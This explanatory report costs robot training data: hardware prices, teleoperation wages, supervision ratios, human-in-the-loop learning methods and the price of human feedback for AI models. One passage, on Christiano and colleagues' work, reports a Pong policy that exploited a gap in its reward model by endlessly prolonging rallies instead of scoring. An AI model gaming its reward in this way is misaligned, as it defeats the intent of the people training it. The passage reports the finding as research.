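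Magnets depend on China even more. According to McKinsey, the country mines about 69 per cent of the world's rare earths and has 90 per cent of the capacity for refining them and processing magnets. It also requires export licences, and Musk has said that a lack of magnets affected Optimus production. Trade restrictions also raise the cost of robots outside China. Roland Berger estimates that American rules on Chinese technology, together with export controls, double or triple the price of critical components.

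Adding capacity to make robot parts takes years. Roland Berger reports that most suppliers of components for actuators and other modules are still testing their products and need at least one to two years to reach mass production. Many hesitate to invest while robot designs keep changing, and Roland Berger doesn't expect designs to settle until around 2028 or 2029. Some designers are switching to cycloidal gears, which McKinsey considers easier to produce in quantity, but Roland Berger expects the newer motors and gears to need one to three years to mature.

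Weak demand also discourages parts suppliers. China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reports, and its government warned of a bubble. Those makers shipped 14,400 robots that year, an average of about 100 each, which is far too few to justify a dedicated gear factory. Without mass production, parts stay expensive, which keeps demand low. In 2026, a lack of paying customers probably held most makers back more than a lack of parts, since shipments could still triple in a year. But an order for several hundred thousand robots would quickly be limited by the supply of gears, screws and magnets.

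### What an hour of hardware costs

Smart Analytics Global expects the industry to earn about $1.6 billion from 60,000 humanoids in 2026, or about $27,000 per robot. AgiBot's revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of the year comes to about $31,000 for each robot it shipped, though some of that revenue may have come from other products and services. Both averages are near the bottom of McKinsey's range for the cost of parts alone, because many of the bestselling models are small and simple.

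Prices should fall further if actuators become cheaper. Roland Berger reports that actuator costs have fallen by up to 50 per cent but thinks mass use requires a further reduction of 50 to 90 per cent. It projects that in 2035 an advanced humanoid will sell for $20,000 to $30,000 and a basic one for $8,000 to $10,000. The advanced model's parts would cost $11,000, including $4,000 for the body's actuators. If the body has 30 actuators, each would cost about $130, compared with the $500 to $2,500 estimated above for current robots.

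For training, what matters is the price of an hour of usable data:

hardware cost per useful hour = (price + repairs) / (years of service × working days per year × useful hours per day)

The table below uses 250 working days a year and the phone-packing fleet's values for time on task and data kept. It leaves out repairs. The service lives are assumptions, because few humanoids have worked long enough to show how long they last.

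| Price | Service life | Daily use | Useful hours in total | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | 3 years | One shift | 3,195 | $8.50 |
| $27,000 | 1 year | One shift | 1,065 | $25 |
| $27,000 | 3 years | Two shifts | 6,390 | $4.20 |
| $27,000 | 3 years | 90% of the day | 9,915 | $2.70 |
| $100,000 | 3 years | One shift | 3,195 | $31 |

Durability therefore matters as much as price. Roland Berger projects that the hands will make up about 13 per cent of the cost of parts. If a pair costs the same share of a $27,000 robot and lasts one year, the owner has to buy two more pairs over three years, which raises the first figure in the table from $8.50 to about $10.60. A second shift would wear the hands out sooner, which would cancel some of its benefit.

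Roland Berger also projects that advanced humanoids will cost about $2 an hour to operate. Even with free electricity and repairs, a $25,000 robot that runs for one shift a day would have to last more than seven years to cost that little. The projection makes sense only for robots that work nearly around the clock, as they might in a warehouse but rarely do in training today.

### Robots that collect data while they work

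A robot that does paid work can supply training data at little extra cost, because a customer has already paid for the machine. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers this the best way to get enough data. Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset he knew of at the time contained about one year of data.

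Gathering 100,000 years of useful data at the one-shift rate in the table would take about 274,000 robots working for three years, and the hardware would cost $7.4 billion. That is a large but possible expense, since investors put $10 billion into robotics in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. The comparison with reading is loose, because nobody knows how many hours of data a general-purpose robot needs, and an hour of reading may teach a model more or less than an hour of handling objects. The $7.4 billion also excludes wages, though using robots that gather data while doing useful work could reduce them.

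The 5 million industrial robots already working in factories are a weaker source of training data than their number suggests. At 16 hours a day each, they would run for a total of 80 million hours, or more than 9,000 years, every day. But most repeat the same movements, as Goldberg notes, and companies save little of the data. A welding robot with a one-minute job repeats it 960 times in 16 hours. Once a policy can reproduce the movement, its error on further copies is close to zero, so the gradients are too small to change its parameters much. Many of these robots also follow a fixed program without cameras, so a policy can't learn from their records how to choose a movement based on what it sees.

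The exceptions could still be valuable. If one hour in a thousand contained something new, such as a misplaced part or a slipping grip, the world's industrial robots would produce 80,000 useful hours a day, about three times the estimate for humanoids in research and data production. But factory owners would have to install cameras and keep the recordings, and most of the new situations would involve welding, painting and similar jobs. Training on this data might make robots more reliable at such work, but it would help little with tasks like folding clothes.

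Parcel sorting offers more variety because the objects change, even though the task stays the same. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort and stack packages in warehouses and postal facilities. He says the machines collected 22 years of data over four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, or roughly one package every seven seconds of recorded time. The robots drop a package a few times an hour, so fewer than one in a hundred attempts fail. Three drops an hour would give about 580,000 over the whole period, and these are the cases from which the system has the most to learn.

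Ambi's total is less impressive as a measure of speed, since it equals the output of five or six robots running without a break. The 96 phone-packing robots could match it in about 470 working days. Ambi's advantage is that customers paid for the sorting. The company also used the experience to develop package stacking, a considerably different task, although Goldberg doesn't quantify how much the old data helped.

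Goldberg's other example is Waymo, which operates robot taxis in several American cities. Its cars collect data as they carry passengers, and the company uses it to improve their driving and to add skills such as merging on highways. Waymo and Ambi both have human operators who help remotely when a machine cannot handle a situation. Both also combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as motion planning based on geometry and physics. Goldberg argues that this combination makes robots reliable enough to sell before they have enough data to learn everything from experience. He knows Ambi first-hand but relies on what others have told him about why Waymo succeeded.

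Humanoids have yet to reach that point. Tesla could collect driving data from millions of cars because people bought the cars to drive, whether or not the software could drive them. An Optimus that cannot work has no such use, and Musk has acknowledged that Tesla has no comparable fleet to gather data from. The company plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots practise in an "Optimus Academy" first. At the phone-packing fleet's rate, they would gather as many hours as Ambi's 22 years in two to five working days, but Tesla would have to pay for all the robots. Tutor Intelligence, a company in Massachusetts, has taken the same approach on a smaller scale, with 100 robot arms that people steer remotely. Its co-founder Josh Gruenstein told the Los Angeles Times that the aim was to give its robot Sonny enough initial ability for the company to start deploying it.

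Some humanoids already earn money, but many of them work as performers or guides, and a dancing robot learns little about handling objects. Shops may be more useful for training. Galbot, a Chinese company that shipped about 1,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, has placed robots in pharmacies and uses data from their sales to improve its software. The stock changes often and the robots have to work 24 hours a day, which exposes faults that laboratory tests miss.

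## How much human work each robot needs

A robot that sorts parcels or works in a pharmacy collects data while a customer pays for its time. Most robots that are still learning earn nothing, and they need people to steer them to record demonstrations, reset the scene between attempts, watch for danger, take over when the policy makes a mistake, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The supervision ratio is the number of robots one person can attend to at once. With a higher ratio, the payroll grows more slowly as robots are added.

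### One operator for each robot

Teleoperation requires one operator for each robot. The operator moves a pair of control arms, or wears sensors on the hands and arms, and the robot immediately copies every movement. This takes both hands and constant attention, so the robot stops if the operator turns to another one. Each hour of teleoperation therefore takes at least one hour of paid work, and running twice as many robots doubles the operator payroll. An employer can copy a trained policy onto another robot for almost no money, but has to recruit and train each additional operator.

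The Los Angeles Times describes the work at Encord, a San Francisco company that records robot movements and sells the data to developers. One of its "robot pilots", Fernando Flores, can spend eight hours a day making a pair of mechanical arms pour the same cup of coffee. After each attempt, he checks for spills and empties the mug back into the pot by hand. A colleague scatters batteries, pens and scissors over a desk, then returns to the controls and makes the arms put everything into an organiser. The pilots keep working during these resets, while the arms stand idle. When Flores spills coffee, he deletes the recording, so some of the paid time produces no usable data. He also sometimes moves the mug and rearranges the counter, because a policy trained on only one layout may fail in any other.

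Operators need practice to steer robots well. *π0.7*, a paper by Ai, Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, reports a test in which ten experienced operators folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. They had used many robots but had never done this task with these arms, and they succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts. They averaged 375 hours of experience, or about nine weeks of full-time work, and all ten were in the top 2 per cent of operators by experience. That implies a pool of at least 500 operators, most of whom had less than 375 hours. An employer who expands quickly or changes to a new type of robot will therefore have many beginners at the controls.

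### The training centres

China has built large centres for this work. At Zhu Kai's centre in Beijing, the country's biggest for humanoids, each robot has its own trainer, according to The Standard. The trainer steers the robot while the equipment records its joint angles and grip force. Zhu said that even one basic skill requires thousands of sets of data. Chinese cities had at least 30 data-collection facilities by the end of 2025, and the Los Angeles Times reports more than 40 state-owned ones.

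A centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and generates more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). That is about 500 for each trainer, or one every 58 seconds of an eight-hour shift. Xinhua does not define a piece of data. If it is one complete attempt, the tasks must be short, since folding the towel in Lei and colleagues' experiment took about 45 seconds. If a longer attempt yields several pieces, the centre records fewer attempts than pieces. Either way, 40 people who each steer one robot for eight hours can produce at most 320 hours of recordings a day. It takes additional work to review, clean and annotate the data, which the centre does before any model learns from it.

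If a "set" in Beijing is similar to a "piece" in Wuhan, Zhu's estimate and the Wuhan figures together imply that a skill needing 5,000 sets would take one trainer ten working days. That is manageable for a single skill, but a robot meant to help in any kitchen needs thousands. Teaching 2,000 skills separately would take 80 trainer-years, at 250 working days a year.

A robot's operator can work from another country. Tutor Intelligence's 100 robot arms are in Massachusetts, but only ten of its remote operators are in Boston, and the others work from Mexico and the Philippines. Gatsby, a robot cleaning service in San Francisco, had an operator in Mexico use a humanoid robot to clean an American home. Its co-founder Aron Frishberg admitted that precise hand movements remain very hard. Remote work lowers operators' wages, but someone still has to be near the robot to pick up whatever it drops.

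### What an hour of steering costs

The cost of teleoperated data depends on the wage, the hardware and the amount of waste:

cost per useful hour = (wage × people per robot + hardware cost per robot-hour) / share of data kept

People per robot is the inverse of the supervision ratio, so it is 1 for teleoperation and 0.25 if one person supervises four robots. The share of data kept here means the fraction of each paid robot-hour that yields usable data, so time lost to resets and faults lowers it too. For the phone-packing robots, this share was about 61 per cent (0.68 × 0.90). A $27,000 robot that runs for one shift a day over three years costs about $5.20 per robot-hour.

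Public figures on teleoperators' wages are scarce. The low-wage example uses 20 yuan (about $2.80) an hour, which The Standard reports Chinese companies offer people to record their own movements without a robot. Teleoperators may earn more, since they need training. The high-wage example assumes $30 an hour for a teleoperator in California, a round number that does not come from any employer.

| Wage | Robots per person | Labour per robot-hour | Hardware per robot-hour | Cost per useful hour |
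|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.80 | 1 | $2.80 | $5.20 | $13 |
| $2.80 | 4 | $0.70 | $5.20 | $10 |
| $30 | 1 | $30 | $5.20 | $58 |
| $30 | 4 | $7.50 | $5.20 | $21 |
| $30 | 10 | $3.00 | $5.20 | $13 |

At the Californian wage, labour makes up 85 per cent of the cost of teleoperation, so a developer can save much more by having each person supervise more robots than by buying cheaper robots. At the Chinese wage, the robot costs more than its operator. Teleoperation in California with ten robots per person would cost about as much as one-to-one teleoperation in China, which helps explain why Chinese centres can afford a trainer for every robot.

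Encord charges clients up to $1,000 per hour of training data, about 17 times the $58 in the table. The difference has to cover the control rigs, a furnished replica of an American home, a copy of a data-centre server rack, quality checks and profit. The $1,000 is a maximum and may include a premium for unusual tasks, but the gap still suggests that wages and robot prices are a poor guide to what a developer pays for a small, made-to-order dataset.

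Paying one operator per robot would raise the price of Goldberg's 100,000 years of data from $7.4 billion for the hardware alone to about $11 billion at the Chinese wage or $50 billion at the Californian wage. At Encord's top price, the total would be $876 billion. Collecting the data in three years would take 274,000 operators, hundreds of times the minimum workforce Physical Intelligence could have had when it tested its ten experts.

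### How one person can attend to several robots

One person can handle more than one robot once a policy controls each robot for part of the time. In phone packing, the median attempt lasted 192 seconds, and about 54 seconds passed before the next one began. If a person had to spend all 54 seconds resetting the scene and scoring the attempt, each robot would take up 22 per cent of that person's time, so one person could serve at most 4.6 robots.

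In practice the limit is lower, because robots finish at random moments and sometimes have to wait for a reset. When one person serves four robots, a standard queueing model, in which attempt and reset times vary randomly around these averages, gives a cycle of about 294 seconds instead of 246, so the four robots do the work of 3.3 robots that never had to wait. With eight robots, the person is busy almost all the time, and the fleet achieves little more than four or five robots would with a person each.

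Google DeepMind tried using more robots per person in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet that attempted tasks 77,000 times over seven months, with more than 20 robots running at once at the busiest times. Each person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones, which were easier to watch. A robot would drive up to a table or counter, where one model described the scene in words and a language model suggested tasks involving the objects. The language model then checked its suggestions against a list of rules that excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or loads too heavy for the arm.

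For each attempt, the system also chose whether the robot would be controlled by a human operator, a simple scripted program for picking things up, or RT-2, an early vision-language-action model. Ahn and colleagues rationed the operators' time according to how many robots each person supervised. When one person supervised three robots, for example, the system chose teleoperation less than a third of the time.

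| Control | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 73,293 | 21% |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

People steered only 4 per cent of the attempts but produced 14 per cent of the successes. The cost formula can be applied by counting only successful attempts as useful and ignoring the time between attempts. At $30 an hour, one-to-one teleoperation with an 82 per cent success rate then costs $43 per useful hour, while four robots per person with a 21 per cent success rate cost $60. The higher ratio reduced the labour in each robot-hour by three quarters, but so many attempts failed that a useful hour became more expensive. Ahn and colleagues wanted varied data more than successful data, and by their measure the tasks were more varied than those in earlier datasets. They kept teleoperation at full pace, even if the other robots had to wait for help,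 because people produced the most varied movements.

A higher ratio also raises the question of which robot should get help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this with 100 simulated robots and 10 simulated supervisors. They measured the return on human effort, which is roughly

(*M*/*N*) × *R* / (1 + *H*)

where *M* is the number of people, *N* the number of robots, *R* the number of successes and *H* the total time people spend helping. The 1 only prevents division by zero when nobody helps. Their best rule sent people first to robots that were stuck, because these could do nothing until someone reset them. Next came robots whose policy was uncertain. The software estimated this by training several copies of the policy on different parts of the data and measuring how much their outputs disagreed. Last came robots that were likely to get stuck soon. Whatever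 the supervisor did while steering became training data for the whole fleet.

As an exception, the rule left stuck robots where they were at the start of training, because a poor policy would soon get them stuck again and people's time was better spent on demonstrations. The method achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives. But the simulated supervisors were fully trained programs that could switch between robots instantly and always knew what was going on. With four real arms, two real people and a simple block-pushing task, the advantage was small. One reason was that a person can push a block in several equally good ways, so a policy trained on such varied examples could be uncertain which way to choose even when it needed no help.

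### Corrections during practice

Faster learning saves labour, as does a higher ratio of robots to people. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that needed one person beside the robot, but only for a few hours per task. It learned to install computer parts, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt over two pulleys, among other tasks.

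The operator first spends about five minutes steering the robot through examples of success and failure. The software uses camera images from these examples to train a classifier, which then judges whether each attempt succeeded. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then begins to practise, and the operator takes over with a specialised mouse whenever the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it cannot undo. These interventions are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves.

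The software keeps one store of all practice data and another of demonstrations, and each training step draws half its examples from each. Corrections go into both stores, and since the demonstration store is small, the policy trains on each correction many times. Luo and colleagues found that short, specific corrections worked best. When the operator often took over for long stretches and finished the task, the critic credited the policy with successes it could not achieve alone, and training became unstable.

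Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. Every policy then succeeded in all of its tests. Policies that only imitated people, given a similar amount of human data, succeeded in 49.7 per cent of tests on average. They succeeded in 29 per cent of tests at installing a memory card and 2 per cent with the timing belt. The practised policies were also 1.8 times as fast. Each policy could do only one narrow task in a fixed workspace, and most tasks took less than ten seconds to perform. A person also had to reset the scene by hand for some tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a newer method of the same kind, still starts each task with 20 demonstrations and relies on a person's corrections during practice.

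### Learning from good and bad attempts

Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a large general-purpose model and to much longer tasks, such as making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The training goes beyond imitation because small errors accumulate. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that when a policy puts the gripper slightly in the wrong place, it creates a situation the demonstrations did not cover. The policy is then more likely to make a larger mistake, and so on until the attempt fails. This is less of a problem for a chatbot that writes a single answer, because its output does not move anything in the world.

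Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use a four-step method in *π∗0.6*. They do the first step once for each task and repeat the other three as needed.

1. People demonstrate the task, and the pretrained model learns to imitate them.
2. The robot attempts the task. In some attempts it works alone, and in others an expert operator takes over to correct mistakes. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
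3. A second model, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until success. It then rates the movements in every recording.
4. The policy trains again on all the data collected for the task, with a label on each movement that tells it whether the movement was good or bad. When the robot next works, the software sets this label to "good".

The ratings in the third step rest on a simple calculation. Each time step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large number of additional points, so the value of a situation is minus the number of steps that the model expects to need. The rating of a movement, known as its advantage, is

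advantage = points during the movement + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the model predicts that the robot has 400 steps to go, so the value is −400. The robot then moves for 50 steps, which is one second. If 330 steps remain, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the movement saved 20 steps compared with the prediction. If the robot has bent the cardboard and now needs 410 steps, the advantage is −50 − 410 + 400 = −60. The software labels a movement as good if its advantage is above a threshold for the task. It labels every human correction as good without checking it.

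This allows the policy to learn from an error that causes a failure only much later. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up the filter handle of an espresso machine at the wrong angle and later cannot insert it. A good value function drops at the bad grasp, before the insertion fails. Because bad movements are labeled and kept, the policy can also use everything the robot has recorded. Amin and colleagues tried an older method that gives bad movements little weight, and it produced much slower policies.

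Corrections alone would not have been enough. Amin and colleagues note that an intervention disrupts the attempt, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that people can do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. The operators therefore corrected large mistakes, and the robots improved the details through practice.

The practice more than doubled the number of espresso drinks and difficult laundry items the robot completed per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90 per cent on everything except the difficult laundry.

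- For folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without any corrections. The number of items folded per hour rose by 50 per cent.
- For boxes, each round had 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

In the box experiment, people took over in three eighths of the attempts. If every attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed, the two rounds took 320 robot-hours, and an operator had to be ready to steer for 120 of them. One operator could then have covered two or three robots, compared with one under teleoperation. Other people had to score and reset all 1,920 attempts. Amin and colleagues say their system is not fully autonomous, because it depends on people for scoring, interventions and resets.

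### Mixed data and spoken instructions

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) introduced a model that needs less human work for each new task, partly because it can learn from recordings that developers would once have thrown away. Each recording has a speed label, and people score its quality from 1 to 5 and mark any mistakes. The model learns how movements differ between good and bad attempts. When it runs, the software prompts it for fast work, a score of 5 and no mistakes.

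Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry. They ranked their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts, and trained separate models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent and on all of them. With the labels, the model kept improving as lower-quality recordings were added, whereas without them the extra data could make it worse. Failed attempts, such as Flores's spilled coffee, can therefore be worth keeping, which raises the share of data kept in the cost formula. The saving is smaller than the formula implies, because a model probably learns less from an hour of failed attempts than from an hour of successful ones, and somebody has to annotate the failures.

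The model can also benefit from human work done for earlier models. Its training data included practice attempts by the specialised π∗0.6 policies, and this single model matched their success rates on laundry, espresso and boxes, and was faster in some cases. It also folded shirts with the industrial arms that the ten experienced operators had tried, although nobody had recorded any laundry folding with those arms. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, about the same as the operators. Developers can therefore collect demonstrations on light, easily steered arms and use the skill on heavy arms that are harder to steer.

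Verbal coaching also reduces the human work needed. When Physical Intelligence told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person gave instructions one at a time, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The company then used these sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. On five new tasks, the robot performed roughly as well with this model as with a live coach. The coach had to stay with one robot during the lessons but didn't need a control rig or skill at steering the robot, and could stop once the second model had learned the sequence.

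It is debatable how new these tasks were. Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset, and described them as quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the public recording shows an arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues concede that it is hard to say which tasks are new with such a large dataset, but argue that whether they are new makes little practical difference if the model recombines familiar skills. That is reasonable for a user who wants a sweet potato cooked, but the difference matters for estimating future labour, because if the model depends on close examples, people will have to record them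 for every new kind of appliance.

Reliability is a clearer limitation. The model often succeeds in more than 90 per cent of attempts at tasks it has trained on, but in only 60 to 80 per cent when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new, so the robot still needs someone nearby in those cases.

Variety in the data seems to help with new tasks. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20 per cent of their robot data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on tasks it had not seen than when they removed a random 20 per cent. An hour of an operator's time is therefore probably more useful for recording a new task than for recording a few hundred more coffee demonstrations. The coffee demonstrations are easier to record, though, because the operator does not need to set up a new scene or learn a new movement.

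### The work that remains when robots practise alone

Steering is the easiest job to reduce, because a robot whose policy can attempt a task no longer needs a person at the controls all the time. People then steer mainly to demonstrate new tasks, and the hours needed depend on how many tasks the robot has to learn and how much they differ from the ones it knows. Some steering will continue after robots go to work. Encord's co-founder Ulrik Hansen told the Los Angeles Times that even skilled robots will need people to take control when something goes wrong. His company plans a centre for this in Hayward, California, and expects to move the work to cheaper places once it knows where robots tend to fail.

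Marking success becomes harder to automate as a policy improves. Luo and colleagues' classifiers were usually right more than 95 per cent of the time, which is good enough when half of all attempts fail. Once a policy succeeds in 99 per cent of attempts, 1,000 attempts contain only 10 failures, while a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy makes 50 errors. Most of the failures it reports would be false alarms. A developer who wants to find and fix the last few failures needs either a much better classifier or a person to check its labels.

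Safety is another reason to keep people nearby, but watching a robot takes less effort than steering one. AutoRT's supervisors could watch up to eight stationary robots. Software that limits an arm's force can also prevent some damage. Repairs take even less time per robot. The phone-packing fleet had one fault for every 22 robot-hours, so if each fault took ten minutes to fix, one technician could look after about 130 robots.

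Resets are the biggest obstacle to having one person serve many robots. If they take 54 seconds of a person's time after every attempt at packing a phone, one person can serve fewer than five robots, even if software does all the other jobs perfectly. Resets are also hard to move to a country with lower wages, because someone or something has to touch the objects. Luo and colleagues scripted the reset for some tasks, which works when the object stays in the gripper or always ends up in the same place. For a towel or a spilled drink, tidying up can be as hard as the task itself. Amin and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model could plan its own resets. This would take robot time away from the task, but a robot-hour at $5.20 is much cheaper than a Californian's hour at $30.

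At that wage, labour and hardware cost the same when one person attends to about six robots. When each person attends to more than that, cheaper or longer-lasting robots save more than further cuts in staff. At 20 yuan an hour, hardware costs more than labour even when every robot has its own trainer, so a Chinese centre has much less financial reason to automate resets. But it would still have to find and train another person for every robot it added.

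## How human feedback is bought and how far it can be stretched

Developers of language models also have to find and train large numbers of people, but they pay most of them to judge or write rather than to steer robots. Developers can get more use out of judgements than out of steering, because a reward model trained on a few thousand judgements can score far more attempts than anyone could watch. How much money this could save in robotics depends on the price of a judgement and on how far developers can trust the models that replace human judges.

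### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate or define. Nobody can easily steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip or write a formula for a good one, yet almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such choices into a training signal for large neural networks. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

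1. The policy acts, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, marks them as equal or skips the pair.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the policy learns to earn high scores from it.

The reward model gives each clip a score, *r*, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

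P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If clip *a* scores 2 and clip *b* scores 1, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person will pick *a*. Training moves the two scores slightly further apart if the person picks *a*, but pushes them the other way almost three times as hard if the person picks *b*, because the prediction was further off. Chess ratings work the same way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so that a careless click would not distort the scores too much.

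They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as walking on four legs. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward formula. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour. The backflip took 900 comparisons, also in under an hour. Human answers ranged from half as useful as error-free artificial ones to equally useful. The exception was the four-legged robot, where human answers were more useful because the instructions told people to prefer an upright posture.

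People saw less than 1 per cent of the policies' behaviour. This saved a lot of money because simulated behaviour cost so little. For a video game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and the 5,000 comparisons cost $36 at the American minimum wage. Because these costs were already similar, the researchers saw little point in reducing the number of comparisons much further.

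### What 50,000 comparisons cost

Modern comparisons usually take longer. Suppose a developer wants 50,000 of them, each takes five minutes, and annotators earn $40 an hour. The work takes

50,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 4,167 hours

and costs about $167,000. One annotator would need two years. A hundred annotators would finish in about 42 hours each, or roughly a working week, for the same wage bill. Twice as many comparisons would cost twice as much however many people shared the work.

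Hiring more people also adds training costs. If each annotator needs four hours of paid training, 100 annotators add $16,000. A thousand annotators would each finish their share of the comparisons in about four hours, but training them would cost $160,000, nearly as much as the comparisons themselves.

Developers can avoid some of the delay by using companies that keep a pool of workers on call, but this shifts the waiting to the workers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a copywriter who joined a project of several hundred people through Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts for AI developers. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting.

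Hiring more annotators reduces mistakes but doesn't settle disagreements about what counts as good. If each annotator picks the better answer 75 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 84 per cent of the time and a vote of five 90 per cent, at three and five times the price. These figures hold only if annotators make mistakes independently. When two doctors disagree about what good treatment is, more votes will show which view is more common but not which is right.

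A developer also cannot collect all the judgements at once, because people can only judge behaviour the policy has already produced. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every comparison at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on endlessly. The early comparisons had not covered such play, so the reward model had not learned to give it a low reward.

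Suppose annotators make the 50,000 comparisons in four rounds, with three days of model training after each. With 100 annotators, each person spends about 10 hours judging per round, and with 1,000, about one hour. Model training takes 12 days in total in both cases.

### What annotators earn

The price of a judgement is the time it takes multiplied by the wage, so it rises quickly when a task is both longer and more specialised. Christiano and colleagues found that viewing time grew roughly in line with clip length, except for very short clips. The reward model learned more from each longer clip, but less per second of video. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, however long it takes to make.

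Reported wages range from a few dollars to a thousand dollars an hour. The table combines figures from the Swedish business site Dagens PS (*Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*), the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*) and the website AI Productivity.

| Work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Data labelling, lowest accounts from workers | €3 | Dagens PS |
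| Labelling for Meta through Mercor, after a cut from $21 in late 2025 | $16 | AI Productivity |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Dagens PS |
| General tasks at Mercor, such as reviewing search results | about $50 | Al Bayan |
| Average at Mercor | about $105 | Al Bayan |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Partners in venture capital firms, highest offers | $1,000 | Al Bayan |

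Many of these are advertised rates, and workers may receive less for their time. Dagens PS notes complaints about unpaid tests and interviews that lead to no work. Rates also differ widely between companies. In early December 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered American workers more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. In law, medicine and finance, the highest rate was $300 and the lowest was $24, though such a broad category probably mixes quite different jobs.

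Developers pay more for human feedback than the workers who provide it earn. The research firm Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what Mercor's customers spend, so an expert who earns $105 an hour costs the customer about $150 to $175.

At these wages, 50,000 judgements could cost between a few hundred dollars and many millions. The times in the last three rows are assumptions, and none of the rows includes the platform's share.

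| Judgement | Time | Wage | Price each | Price of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two short clips | 4 seconds | $7.25 | $0.008 | $400 |
| Comparing two written answers | 5 minutes | $40 | $3.33 | $167,000 |
| A doctor's review of a medical answer | 30 minutes | $180 | $90 | $4.5 million |
| An expert's question, ideal answer and marking criteria | 3 hours | $105 | $315 | $15.8 million |

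### What developers spend

Leading AI developers each spent roughly $1 billion a year on training data made by people, according to a 2025 Time magazine investigation cited in Lu (2025), *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, from the recruiting company Pin. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from makers of foundation models. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. Forbes put the spending of the six largest at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

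These are large sums, but computing costs far more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. All model makers together paid Mercor less than a tenth of that in the same period.

The biggest developers could therefore afford much more feedback than they buy, if enough suitable people were available. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand is three to four times what his company can supply, according to Dagens PS. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for narrow specialities. Contractor hours overall are plentiful. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, which buys about 38,000 hours at $105 an hour. The 50,000 comparisons in the example would take about a ninth of those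 hours.

Some of this demand is temporary. Al Bayan reports that projects in a field tend to shrink once the model has learned the skill. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor said that within a few weeks she had to correct the model much less. Developers then move on to harder questions, which fewer people are qualified to work on.

### Feedback that users give free

Chatbot users give feedback without being paid. They press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between two answers, or ask for another attempt. Each signal costs the developer almost nothing, and the supply grows with the number of users.

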